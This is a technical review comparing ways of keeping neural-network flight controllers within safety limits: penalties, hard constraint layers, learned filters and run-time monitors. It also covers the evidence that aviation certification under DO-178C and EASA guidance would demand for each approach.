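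The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

The developers also needed a measurable definition of a nuisance. They defined "time available" as how much longer the system could wait to start a recovery and still avoid the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers treated a recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds available as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

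This leaves little room for safety margins. In the 2016 incident, the aircraft fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds is roughly 1,400 feet. To avoid nuisance recoveries, the allowances for terrain data, sensor errors and delays must all fit within that distance. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and a mode for low-level flying, whose smaller margins mean fewer interruptions but less protection.

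False alarms can outnumber real ones even when both are rare. Suppose an aircraft faces one real collision threat every 100,000 flight hours and its monitor gives one false alarm every 1,000 hours. Even if the monitor catches every real threat, 100 out of 101 activations will be false.

Needless interventions interrupt the flight and can lead the operator to switch the monitor off. Interventions can also be frequent because the network keeps breaking its limits, and training can reduce these. In the docking experiment in the table, the monitor intervened about 242 times per run for agents trained without a penalty and about once per run for agents trained with one.

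## What does each approach cost in performance and computing time?

A safety limit can worsen the aircraft's performance at its task, lengthen training, and slow the computation of each command, and engineers have to write it in a form that software can use. With a learned constraint, nearly all of the added work comes before flight, because the finished network does the same arithmetic as one trained without penalties. A hard-coded constraint also adds arithmetic to every command.

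### One obstacle course, five controllers

Min and Azizan compared the main options on a single task, driving a simulated ground vehicle around two elliptical obstacles towards a target. The vehicle's state consisted of its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate, and the controller commanded its linear and angular acceleration. Each obstacle had its own barrier function, giving two linear limits on these commands.

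The cost of a run was the squared distance from the target, summed over 50 steps of 0.02 seconds, plus much smaller terms for speed, turn rate and control effort. A vehicle that never moved would have a cost of about 1,400. Each network added a correction to the same conventional controller, which ignored the obstacles. The last row of the table shows that controller without a network, but with a filter that changed each command to the nearest one satisfying both limits.

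| Method | Cost (lower is better) | Maximum violation | Mean violation | Training (minutes) | Running the test set (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 421.92 | 157.62 | 118.92 | 256 | 0.23 |
| Network trained with penalties | 480.10 | 6.92 | 3.95 | 255 | 0.22 |
| DC3 | 480.21 | 6.86 | 3.88 | 638 | 15.71 |
| HardNet-Aff | 518.85 | 0 | 0 | 370 | 2.71 |
| Filter on a fixed controller | 948.32 | 0 | 0 | – | 579.29 |

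HardNet's task cost was about 8% higher than the penalised network's and 45% lower than the filter's. The penalised network broke the limits, so the 8% difference does not compare equally safe controllers. In the earlier pitch-rate example, with a target of 10 degrees per second and a limit of 8, obeying the limit gives a squared task error of 4. A squared penalty with a weight of 10 gives an error of 3.3, which is 17% lower, but only because the pitch rate exceeds the limit.

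The violations in the table, however, measure how far the commands exceeded the barrier limits, summed over a whole run. Those limits are stricter than avoiding a collision requires, so a vehicle can violate them without hitting an obstacle. In the run that Min and Azizan plotted, the penalised vehicle passed both obstacles without touching them.

The filter performed badly because it changed each command as little as possible and could not plan a better route. Some of the poor performance may also come from the underlying controller, which was not trained for this task. A fairer test would apply the filter to the commands of a trained network.

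The task also suited HardNet, which can handle only as many independent limits as there are commands. With two obstacles and two commands, it could not also enforce a cap on acceleration. In the original CAffNet study, Zhao and colleagues gave a simulated wheeled robot more limits, with three obstacles, a bounded area, and ranges for its speed and turn rate. CAffNet broke none of them, while HardNet and a penalised network each broke 2.6%. But CAffNet's average cost was about 862,000, against 451,000 for HardNet and 438,000 for the penalised network. Some of that difference comes from driving around obstacles that the other two hit.

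### When a hard limit improves the result

Min and Azizan also measured accuracy in the experiment where networks learned a curve from 50 points in the middle of an interval. Across the whole interval, from −2 to 2, HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network, 2.36 for a network trained with penalties and 1.15 for DC3.

The limits helped because, where there were no training points, they lay close to the true curve. At an input of 2, for example, the true value is −2 and the limit is −1.5, so the layer brings any output above −1.5 to within half a unit of the true value. When the training points covered the whole range, HardNet lost its advantage, with an error of 0.06 compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the other methods.

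Most flight limits contain less information than this. A maximum angle of attack of 15 degrees doesn't indicate whether the aircraft should now be at 3 degrees or 8, so such a limit probably won't improve a controller's accuracy in unfamiliar conditions nearly as much.

HardNet also did better than the penalised network on the optimisation problem with 50 equality and 50 inequality constraints. Lower values are better on this problem, and HardNet reached −14.10, compared with −13.13 for the penalised network and −14.28 for the best solution found by a conventional solver. HardNet probably beat the penalised network because it trained on the task objective alone after a warm start, whereas the penalised network's training balanced that objective against penalties throughout.

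### A hard override against a Lagrangian penalty

In May 2026, Haroon and colleagues reported a more direct comparison from the experiments described in the previous section, in which networks chose how long to wait before each new command. Long waits free the processor and the communication link for other work. The first quadrotor tested could move only in a vertical plane.

Both versions predicted the tilt angle at the next step and flagged any command that would take it past a threshold, which was 9.6 degrees for the quadrotor. In the hard version, a backup controller replaced the flagged command and the wait dropped to its minimum. In the Lagrangian version, the flagged command was still carried out but the network was penalized, and the penalty's multiplier rose whenever more than 1% of commands were flagged. The researchers trained each version from three random seeds and tested every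 network in 100 runs of up to 50 seconds.

| System | Average wait, hard override (s) | Average wait, Lagrangian (s) | Time steps over the threshold, hard override | Time steps over the threshold, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.304 | 0% | 7.95% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.149 | 0% | 0% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0% | 35.40% |

The Lagrangian version therefore allowed waits 21 to 52% shorter than the hard override's across the three systems. These figures come from the best network saved during each training run. By the end of training, the Lagrangian quadrotor was over its threshold on 59% of steps. The pendulum was over its threshold on an average of 43% of steps, with a standard deviation of 49 points between seeds, so the multiplier kept it within the limit in some runs and failed badly in others.

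Haroon and colleagues argue that the override lets the network choose how long to wait without also having to ensure safety. A network trained with only a penalty has to leave its own safety margin, and it chooses short waits because a misjudgement matters more the longer a command is held. With the override, the backup catches a misjudged wait, so training can explore long ones. The hard version also penalised each override during training, so the winning design combined a hard rule with a penalty.

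A quadrotor that exceeded its tilt threshold had not crashed, since the simulation ended a run only at 30 degrees of tilt. The zeros for the override follow from its design. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that a combined measure of the state does not grow while the backup is in control, which does not by itself guarantee that the tilt stays below the threshold.

Long waits also reduced accuracy. The quadrotor with the override typically strayed 37 centimetres horizontally from its hover point, whereas a conventional controller that updated every 0.04 seconds kept it within about 2 centimetres.

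The advantage disappeared on a more realistic quadrotor with 12 state variables, where the researchers used SAC, a different learning algorithm. The Lagrangian version had no violations and waited 0.31 seconds on average, compared with 0.30 for the hard version. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to SAC's reward for varied commands, which keeps the network away from the threshold. Some of the penalty's poor results on the simpler systems may therefore be due to the learning algorithm used there.

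### What decides the difference

A limit removes options, so it can never raise the best score a controller could achieve on a task. If a constrained controller scores higher than an unconstrained one, it must have trained better or coped better with unfamiliar inputs. Engineers have to weigh that possible gain against any performance lost to the limit.

A safety constraint reduces performance only slightly if it usually permits the best commands. Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH, a learned safety filter, on a simulated walking humanoid. Without the filter, the robot stayed out of its protected area in 80% of runs, and adding the filter lowered the score by only 3%. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start, it stayed safe in only 22% of runs without the filter. FAITH raised that to 85% but lowered the score by 35%, largely because the robot gave up its balance to avoid the area.

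Any limit reduces performance more when the safe set is conservative. In the pitch-rate example, a margin that lowers the limit from 8 to 7 degrees per second raises the squared error from 4 to 9. Zhang and colleagues ran the walking task with hand-built barrier filters, which treated the robot as a point whose velocity could change instantly. A cautious setting matched FAITH's safety rate of 99.95% but kept only 90% of the unfiltered score, while a loose setting kept 98% of the score but lowered the safety rate to 94.8%.

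The same effect appeared in the experiment where Zhao and colleagues trained a barrier's α together with the controller. Letting a solver adjust a badly chosen α at each step cut the filter's cost from 1,095 to 574. This recovered most of the loss from the bad choice, but a well-chosen fixed α still had a lower cost, at 379.

Performance also depends on whether the network trained with the limit in place. In a simulated driving task, FAITH scored 19.2 with 100% safe runs when the task network trained through the filter, and 9.0 with 98.4% safe runs when it did not. A new task network trained through an already finished filter scored 18.5. The benefit therefore came from the task network adapting to the filter, and the filter did not have to keep changing. Training with a monitor had a less consistent effect in the 880-agent study.

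Few of these results come from aircraft. HardNet's vehicle and CAffNet's robot drive on the ground, FAITH's main tests use a humanoid, and the experiment with α uses a moving point. Haroon and colleagues simulated two quadrotors, but only in hover. Zhao and colleagues also compared CAffNet with its lighter version on a seven-variable model of a fixed-wing aircraft. The lighter version ran faster but had a higher (worse) cost function value after the same number of training rounds. The test left out networks trained with penalties, so it cannot show which approach would fly an aeroplane better.

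### Training time and engineering effort

Penalties added almost nothing to training time in the ground-vehicle experiment, while HardNet added 45%. On the optimisation problem with 100 constraints, HardNet took 17 times as long to train as the penalised network (22 minutes against 78 seconds). On the wheeled robot, each round of training took about four times as long with CAffNet as with penalties.

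CAffNet's training time grows with its number of candidate points. On a smaller optimisation problem with five outputs and 11 inequality limits, it had 1,023 candidates, and training took 116 times as long as with penalties. The lighter version reduced the candidates to 473, which cut training time by 44%.

The time for a single training run understates the computing time penalties require, because engineers have to find a suitable weight by trial and error. For the ground vehicle, two runs with different weights would take 510 minutes, longer than HardNet's single run of 370 minutes. Lagrangian training adjusts the weight automatically, but engineers still have to choose the budget and the multiplier's step size. Haroon and colleagues also trained each version of their main controller with 11 different values for the weight placed on long waits. Running all 11 in parallel on one workstation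 took about an hour for the simpler systems and 13 to 15 hours for the 12-variable quadrotor.

A hard-coded limit requires less tuning but more modelling. For the ground vehicle, Min and Azizan needed equations of motion, an ellipse for each obstacle, and a second-order barrier. For each quadrotor, Haroon and colleagues had to linearise the model, design a backup controller, and find the tilt at which the backup would reach its maximum turning force. They then set the override at 80% of that angle. Engineers would have to repeat this work whenever a modification changed how the aircraft responds.

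FAITH needs no model or barrier formula, but engineers have to train a safety critic, a backup policy and a filter alongside the task network. None of these studies measured engineers' working hours, so those hours can't be compared with the training times.

### Worst-case execution time

Flight software runs on a fixed schedule. The simulated Citation's control loop runs 100 times a second, so the computer has 10 milliseconds to read the sensors, run the network, apply the limits and do any monitoring. The relevant measure of computing time is therefore the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on a given processor for any input.

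An enforcement layer can be fast on average and still miss deadlines. Suppose it has 2 milliseconds to run, and its solver usually takes 0.5 milliseconds but needs 4 for one command in a million. At 100 commands a second, it would miss a deadline about once every three hours. The slow cases could also be the dangerous ones, because a solver may need more steps when several limits apply at once.

Most of the published timings are averages from fast workstations or data-centre processors, and many cover a whole test set. In the curve-fitting experiment, HardNet took 0.88 milliseconds for 401 inputs, but a single input might take nearly as long because such hardware can process many inputs together. These timings are useful for comparing methods on the same machine, but they don't show whether a method would meet a deadline on a flight computer.

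Counting operations gives a better idea of the computing time. A network the size of Min and Azizan's needs at least 40,000 multiplications per command, while HardNet's projection for two limits and two commands needs only a few dozen. HardNet still took 12 times as long as the penalised network in the vehicle test, probably because the software also had to evaluate the barriers and because graphics processors are inefficient at short sequences of small calculations. On an ordinary flight processor, the projection itself should add very little computing time.

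HardNet performs the same number of operations for every command, so its worst-case computing time is easy to bound. CAffNet can skip its candidates when the network's output is already permitted. This lowers the average time but not the worst case, so the schedule must always leave time for all the candidates.

In the moving-point experiment, the lighter CAffNet took only 17% less time than a standard solver-based filter (11.3 seconds against 13.6 for the test set). For a flight computer, CAffNet's fixed number of steps may matter more than the time saved, because a solver's number of steps depends on the input, which makes its worst-case computing time harder to bound.

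Solver-free layers were already fast before these studies. Tordesillas and colleagues first released RAYEN in 2023 and report that it enforces 1,000 quadratic limits on 1,000 outputs with 8 milliseconds of overhead. In networks that approximate solutions to constrained trajectory-planning problems, RAYEN ran 20 to 7,468 times faster than other state-of-the-art algorithms. A flight controller with three or four commands is a far smaller problem, but RAYEN can only enforce limits that stay the same in every state.

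A learned filter can avoid the solver too. FAITH corrects each command with one pass through a network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that network with a search through 1,025 sampled commands, the controller ran 18 times slower. On a real humanoid, FAITH set new joint targets 50 times a second, and a simple conventional controller tracked them 1,000 times a second. In a similar arrangement on an aircraft, the network would have 20 milliseconds to compute each command while a faster inner loop steadied the aircraft.

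The long waits between commands that Haroon and colleagues achieved reduce the processor's average load, but not its worst-case load. Whenever the override acts, the next command is due after the minimum wait of 0.04 seconds, so the processor must always be able to meet that deadline.

Whether a safety proof holds can also depend on the update interval. On the 12-variable quadrotor, holding each backup command for more than about 0.037 seconds made the backup controller unstable in the linearised model. The minimum wait was 0.04 seconds, so the override had no valid safety proof, although the trained network never triggered it in the tests. Haroon and colleagues suggest a shorter minimum wait or a backup redesigned for the longer one.

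## What evidence would an aviation authority want for each approach?

For a function that could destroy an aircraft, an aviation authority would want evidence of how engineers specified, built and checked the system, in addition to good test results. Authorities want more evidence as the possible harm grows.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed, and put each failure in one of five hazard classes. The class determines the design assurance level, which sets how rigorously they must develop the software. For large airliners, US and European guidance also sets a target failure rate for each class.

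| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | One in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload, inconvenience | 10⁻³ | D |
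| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The demands are lighter for small aircraft. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could lead to loss of control.

Target failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software fails because of design errors, which cause a failure every time the triggering conditions occur. DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for airborne software, therefore sets objectives for developing and checking a program rather than assigning it a failure rate. The number of objectives ranges from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

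Many of these objectives concern tracing. Engineers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. Every piece of code must trace back to a low-level requirement, and every low-level requirement to a high-level one, unless engineers justify it separately. Engineers also base the tests on the requirements, then measure which code the tests ran. Code that no test reached may mean a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

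At level A, the tests must run every line and also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The rule "if the aircraft is descending and below the threshold, pull up" needs three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Engineers also test the software with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, as Military & Aerospace Electronics describes.

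For the altitude floor in earlier sections, the high-level requirement is that the aircraft must not descend below it. A low-level requirement gives the smallest permitted upward acceleration during a descent, A(1 − αh/|w|), where h is the height that would remain after a full pull-up. In one test, the aircraft is 100 metres above the floor and descending at 40 m/s, and the expected result is 7.5 m/s². If an auditor asks why the code divides by the vertical speed, engineers can follow the trace back to the stopping distance and then to the floor.

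### Why trained weights break the trace

The program that runs a neural network is short, and engineers can trace and test it like any other code. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no requirement specifies whether a particular weight should be 0.137 or 0.152.

According to the FAA, traceability breaks between the requirements for the network and the network itself. The designer can't derive low-level requirements that describe the trained weights, or show that the weights cover the higher-level requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the standards bodies working on a replacement for this step, likewise say that a machine produces the low-level design and that nobody can trace it directly to the functions the aircraft needs.

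Measuring which code the tests ran no longer helps much either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. A network that commands a stall at one rare combination of speed and bank could therefore reach full coverage in a test that never included that combination.

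Failure analysis is also harder. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and work out the effect of each, but they may be unable to identify a network's anomalous behaviours in advance. To address this, the FAA suggests extensively stress testing the network by itself, then testing the system and the whole aircraft.

The missing trace matters much less at level D, where DO-178C does not require low-level requirements or coverage measurement. A network can therefore meet the objectives if it passes tests of its high-level requirements and engineers control its development properly. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel concluded in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that existing standards can accommodate a low-criticality machine-learning system.

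Collins Aerospace has taken a system of this kind through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of a slower algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins documented the network's design, operational design domain (the conditions under which it is specified to work), training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved the method of compliance in an issue paper, a document that settles how a project will satisfy the rules. A pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion, but a network that moves the elevator has no such safeguard unless engineers build one.

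### Why flight testing cannot fill the gap

The 3/N rule for simulated encounters also applies to flight hours. A system that fails at a constant rate of p per hour has a chance of e⁻ᵖᴺ of flying N hours without failing, and this drops to 5% when N is about 3/p. Showing a rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence therefore takes three billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. The ATSB's 28 million flight hours without another pitch-down like that of Qantas Flight 72 are less than 1% of the three billion needed. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers fixed the fault, they would be testing different software and would arguably have to start again.

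A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would complete the three billion flight hours needed in 125 days. But the result would be valid only to the extent that the simulator matches the real aircraft and the weather it flies in.

Testing is more practical when the target is less strict. Showing a failure rate below one per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which 100 drones flying ten hours a day would complete in a month. This supports the FAA's plan to gain experience first on experimental aircraft, small drones and less critical functions. AIA, the trade association of US aerospace manufacturers, also wants regulators to begin with lower-risk applications.

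### The rules in December 2026

The European regulator, EASA, has published most of the detailed guidance on machine learning, but its first binding rules are still proposals. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins, describe EASA's approach as standards first and the FAA's as applications first.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Non-binding guidance, March 2024 | Mainly supervised learning, with a human in charge or overseeing |
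| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, with a human in charge or overseeing |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard, due 31 December 2026 | Machine learning, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow |
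| FAA roadmap | Strategy, 2024 | Principles for approving individual projects |

Issue 02 replaces the missing trace with learning assurance. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, until engineers have adequate confidence that the trained network meets its requirements and works on new inputs and under disturbances. Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the network and verifying it, so the whole process is W-shaped.

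The objectives in the second V require engineers to define the operational design domain, show that their data are complete, accurate and representative of it, and test the network on data they did not use for training. Engineers must also show that converting the network for the flight computer has not degraded it. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the domain, so the study proposes a standard table format.

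Another objective is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than in its tests. If a controller flies N independent test flights, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 5% chance that its true violation rate exceeds the measured one by more than √(ln 20/(2N)). For a million flights, this margin is about 0.12 percentage points, over a million times larger than a target of one in a billion. If there were no violations, the 3/N rule would give a tighter bound of three in a million, still 3,000 times too large.

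Perhaps for this reason, EASA's first step is cautious. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it as initially accepting only applications whose machine-learning parts use offline supervised learning and contain no items at assurance level A or B. This excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning and any network whose own assurance level is A or B, whatever its training method.

NPA 2025-07 would turn the guidance into rules, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The proposal deals with Level 1 systems, which assist a human, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically under human oversight. A reinforcement-learning controller on a drone that flies without real-time human involvement would belong to Level 3, so it would fall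 outside the proposal on both counts. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including those on initial airworthiness and uncrewed aircraft.

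Proposed Issue 03, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August, brings such a drone into the guidance for the first time. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposal's opening chapters, describes two ideas that bear on flight limits. At Level 3, an independent oversight system could replace a watchful human, a role similar to that of a run-time monitor. A system that makes operations safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where failure would be catastrophic.

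The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to supply the detailed process. EUROCAE, the European body, and SAE, its American partner, are writing it jointly. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The list of deliverables for *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group responsible, now gives a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

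The FAA has no counterpart to learning assurance. It expects its existing regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, to be adequate for networks that stay fixed in service. It accepts that the software guidance supporting those regulations is not adequate, and it addresses the gaps project by project. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* goes further, stating that the current certification specifications for small aeroplanes are themselves inadequate for machine learning.

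US research has gone further than US guidance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) works through a safety argument for a level A function, using three "overarching properties" in place of DO-178C's long list of objectives. Engineers must show that they specified the right behaviour, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The third property is especially hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify which weights are extra. The report covers only supervised learning, and by its own account the method needs more work.

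### The case for a learned altitude floor

Engineers can organise their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a template for machine learning that covers each stage from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. A later version, AMLAS-RL, adapts it to reinforcement learning.

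Suppose a large uncrewed cargo aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude while cruising, and dropping below it would be catastrophic. In the first design, only a network trained with penalties keeps the aircraft above that altitude.

| Claim | Evidence | Weak step |
|---|---|---|
| The floor and the operational design domain are right | Hazard analysis; stated ranges of speed, weight, wind and icing | A condition that nobody listed |
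| The training objective expresses the limit | Review of the reward and penalties; a search for loopholes | The best-scoring controller may still break the limit occasionally |
| The simulated flights represent the domain | Records of which conditions they covered; comparison of the simulator with flight tests | Rare combinations of conditions |
| The trained network keeps the aircraft above the floor throughout the domain | Independent test flights; a proof covering the network and the aircraft's motion | Tests can't reach one in a billion, and proofs handle only a few variables |
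| The network on the aircraft behaves like the one that engineers tested | Comparison of outputs on the flight computer; timing measurements | Rounding differences close to the floor |

The argument depends mostly on the fourth claim. A proof would support that claim best, and a supplement to DO-178C already lets engineers use formal proofs in place of some tests. But the certificate for the simulated tilt-rotor, which had three state variables, showed only that at most one flight in 20 would fail. To show a failure rate of at most one in a billion by the same method, engineers would need a certificate function that starts at no more than 1 and reaches a billion in every unsafe state.

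The third claim is also harder to support for reinforcement learning than for the supervised networks that EASA had in mind. An auditor can check a supervised network's fixed set of labelled examples for gaps and errors, but a reinforcement-learning agent creates its own data as it flies. Those data include fewer dangerous states as the agent improves, so engineers would have to show separately that the test flights start from enough states near the floor.

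The last claim is the easiest to support. A trained network does the same arithmetic for every input, so engineers can measure its execution time and compare its outputs with the original's over millions of states.

### The case for a hard-coded altitude floor

In the second design, fixed software checks every command from the same network and, if necessary, raises the upward acceleration to the minimum that the barrier condition allows. This software could be an enforcement layer or a separate monitor.

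| Claim | Evidence | Weak step |
|---|---|---|
| The floor and the operational design domain are right | Hazard analysis; stated ranges of speed, weight, wind and icing | A condition that nobody listed |
| Commands that satisfy the condition keep the aircraft above the floor | Mathematical proof; flight tests that bound gusts and model error | The assumed bounds |
| Such a command is always available | Flight tests of the strongest pull-up at the least favourable weights and speeds | Ice, damage or a weak actuator |
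| The measured height and vertical speed are right | Failure analysis of the sensors; tests with injected faults | A false value that passes every check |
| The software computes the condition correctly and on time | DO-178C tracing, tests and coverage at level A; worst-case execution time | Special cases such as division by zero |
| No command reaches the actuators without the check | Analysis of shared processors, memory and power | A fault that stops the network and the check together |

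None of these claims depends on why the network produced a command. Authorities have also examined this kind of evidence for decades. For the fifth claim, engineers would test the condition at an ordinary point, such as 100 metres and 40 m/s, and at the edge of the safe set, where a descent at about 44.7 m/s requires the full 10 m/s². They would also test level flight, where the formula would divide by zero, and the case where the network outputs "not a number".

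The second and third claims are harder to establish. If the barrier allows for gusts of up to 2 m/s², and a stronger gust strikes during a fast descent close to the floor once in a million flight hours, the floor fails at up to that rate even though the proof is correct. A target of one in a billion therefore applies to the assumptions too. Engineers still have an easier task than with the learned floor, because they can measure two physical quantities, gust strength and pull-up performance, separately and add a margin to each.

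An authority would want evidence about the network in this design as well. The FAA's rules require equipment to perform its intended function, and a controller that keeps the aircraft above its altitude floor but can't follow the route doesn't meet that requirement. Engineers would also have to show that frequent corrections don't create a new hazard, for example by making the aircraft oscillate.

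### How a shared sensor defeats both

Suppose the network gives a command that would take the aircraft through the floor once every 1,000 flight hours, and a separate monitor misses one such command in a million. If the two fail independently, the floor fails at a rate of

```
10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour
```

which just meets the target. This is a large saving in evidence. Supporting the network's figure takes about 3,000 failure-free test hours instead of three billion, as long as the tests resemble service.

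Now suppose the network and the monitor read their height from the same sensor, and once every ten million hours it reads dangerously high without anyone detecting the fault. The network descends because it appears to have room, and the monitor approves the descent for the same reason. The rate becomes

```
10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per flight hour
```

which is about 100 times the target. Making the monitor a thousand times more reliable would change the total by only 1%. Giving the monitor its own sensor reduces the first term to 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹³, provided that the same cause can't mislead both sensors. Two pressure sensors might ice up together, so a radio altimeter beside a pressure sensor would make a stronger case.

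A shared assumption can also make the network and the monitor fail together, even if they have separate sensors and processors. Suppose the network issues unsafe commands at a rate of 10⁻³, and one in 1,000 of those commands comes when ice has made the pull-up weaker than what the monitor is designed for. The monitor fails in those cases, so the combined failure rate is at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

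Engineers can calculate the figure of one miss in a million for random hardware faults, but DO-178C gives them no rate for errors in the monitor's code. They would have to support that part of the claim by developing the code to level A.

### Can a monitor lower the network's assurance level?

Under ARP4754, the industry guideline for aircraft systems, engineers can take credit for independence when it would take two failures to cause a catastrophe. They may then develop one item to level A and the other to a level as low as C, or both to level B. A level A monitor could therefore allow a level C network. This would matter a great deal for a supervised network in Europe, where EASA's initial exclusion covers levels A and B but not C.

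Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires engineers to apply the full rigour of whatever level a machine-learning component has, even if the component is part of a larger system. It is less clear whether an independent monitor could justify assigning the component a lower level in the first place. ASTM F3269, the standard for run-time assurance, is based on the idea that it can, since the standard places trust in the monitor and the recovery function.

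An enforcement layer inside the network would have trouble qualifying as independent. Under ARP4754, the independence of two items depends on whether one fault could defeat both and whether one development mistake could affect both. If the layer is the last operation in the network's program, it shares the network's processor, memory and input data. Engineers would then have to develop the whole program to level A, including the software library that runs the network.

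They can avoid this by keeping two copies of the same arithmetic. The copy inside the network lets training adapt to the limit and earns no safety credit. A separate team writes the second copy to level A, and it runs in its own protected part of the computer or on another processor, with its own sensors. The nearest-point projection for a single limit is only a few lines long, so duplicating it takes little work. Any change to the limit would have to be made in both copies, or the second would start correcting commands that were permitted during training.

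Researchers also doubt that a monitor suits every function. AVSI, an aerospace research consortium, lists as an open question the conditions under which the Simplex architecture cannot work. The altitude floor is easy to monitor because software can check it from height, vertical speed and a simple model. A network that finds a runway in a camera image is harder to monitor, since checking its answer may require another system that can find the runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, assessed run-time assurance as one way to reduce the risk and still called for new standards specific to AI.

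### Solvers, verifiers and training software

An optimisation solver that computes commands in flight is airborne software, so it needs level A evidence if it enforces a limit whose violation would be catastrophic. Its code is traceable because it is ordinary code, but engineers must also bound the number of iterations, show that rounding errors can't invalidate the answer, and specify what happens when no solution exists.

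A closed formula avoids the problem for the altitude floor. Where several limits make a solver necessary, engineers could rely on a check of its answer rather than on the solver itself. Finding a command that satisfies ten limits may take many iterations, but checking one takes only ten weighted sums and comparisons. If the check fails or the answer is late, the software uses a backup command. A faulty solver could then reduce performance but not break the limits, as long as the backup is safe in every state where the software might need it. Meeting that requirement takes most of the work of building a Simplex monitor.

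Software that engineers use on the ground follows different rules. If a tool's mistakes could go unnoticed, engineers must qualify it, meaning show that they can rely on it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The concept paper treats training software in much the same way, and requires qualification only if engineers claim credit for the training process. For the hard-coded floor, they have no reason to claim it. For the learned floor, they could rely on tests of the finished weights, but if they argued that training reliably produces safe controllers, they would have to qualify the training software too.

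The learned floor may also depend on a network verifier. A bug in the verifier could hide a violation, so engineers would have to qualify the verifier or have a smaller program check each proof. Few verifiers were written to aviation standards, and many don't account for rounding, so checking the proofs is more attractive for verifiers that can produce checkable ones.

### What retraining reopens

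When engineers change a few lines of conventional code, they can trace which requirements and tests the change affects. They can't do this after retraining a network, because retraining can alter every weight. The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version and wants methods that keep the effort proportionate to the change, but it has not yet prescribed a method. AVSI's open questions include how much retraining a network needs after engineers change a sensor or the network's structure.

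After retraining a network with a learned floor, engineers have to re-establish their claims about its behaviour and its conversion for the flight computer. If they changed the simulated flights or the penalties, they have to re-establish their claims about those too. Only the hazard analysis and the description of the operational design domain need no further work. The engineers could reuse their test scenarios and proof scripts, but they would have to run all of them again.

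If the network is retrained but the check, its sensors and the aircraft stay the same, all six claims for the hard-coded floor can remain valid. The failure-rate calculation may no longer hold, because it assumed that the network gives one unsafe command per 1,000 hours. If the retrained network gives one every hour, the floor would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour with the same monitor, a thousand times the target. Engineers would need another 3,000 representative hours without an unsafe command to support the old figure.

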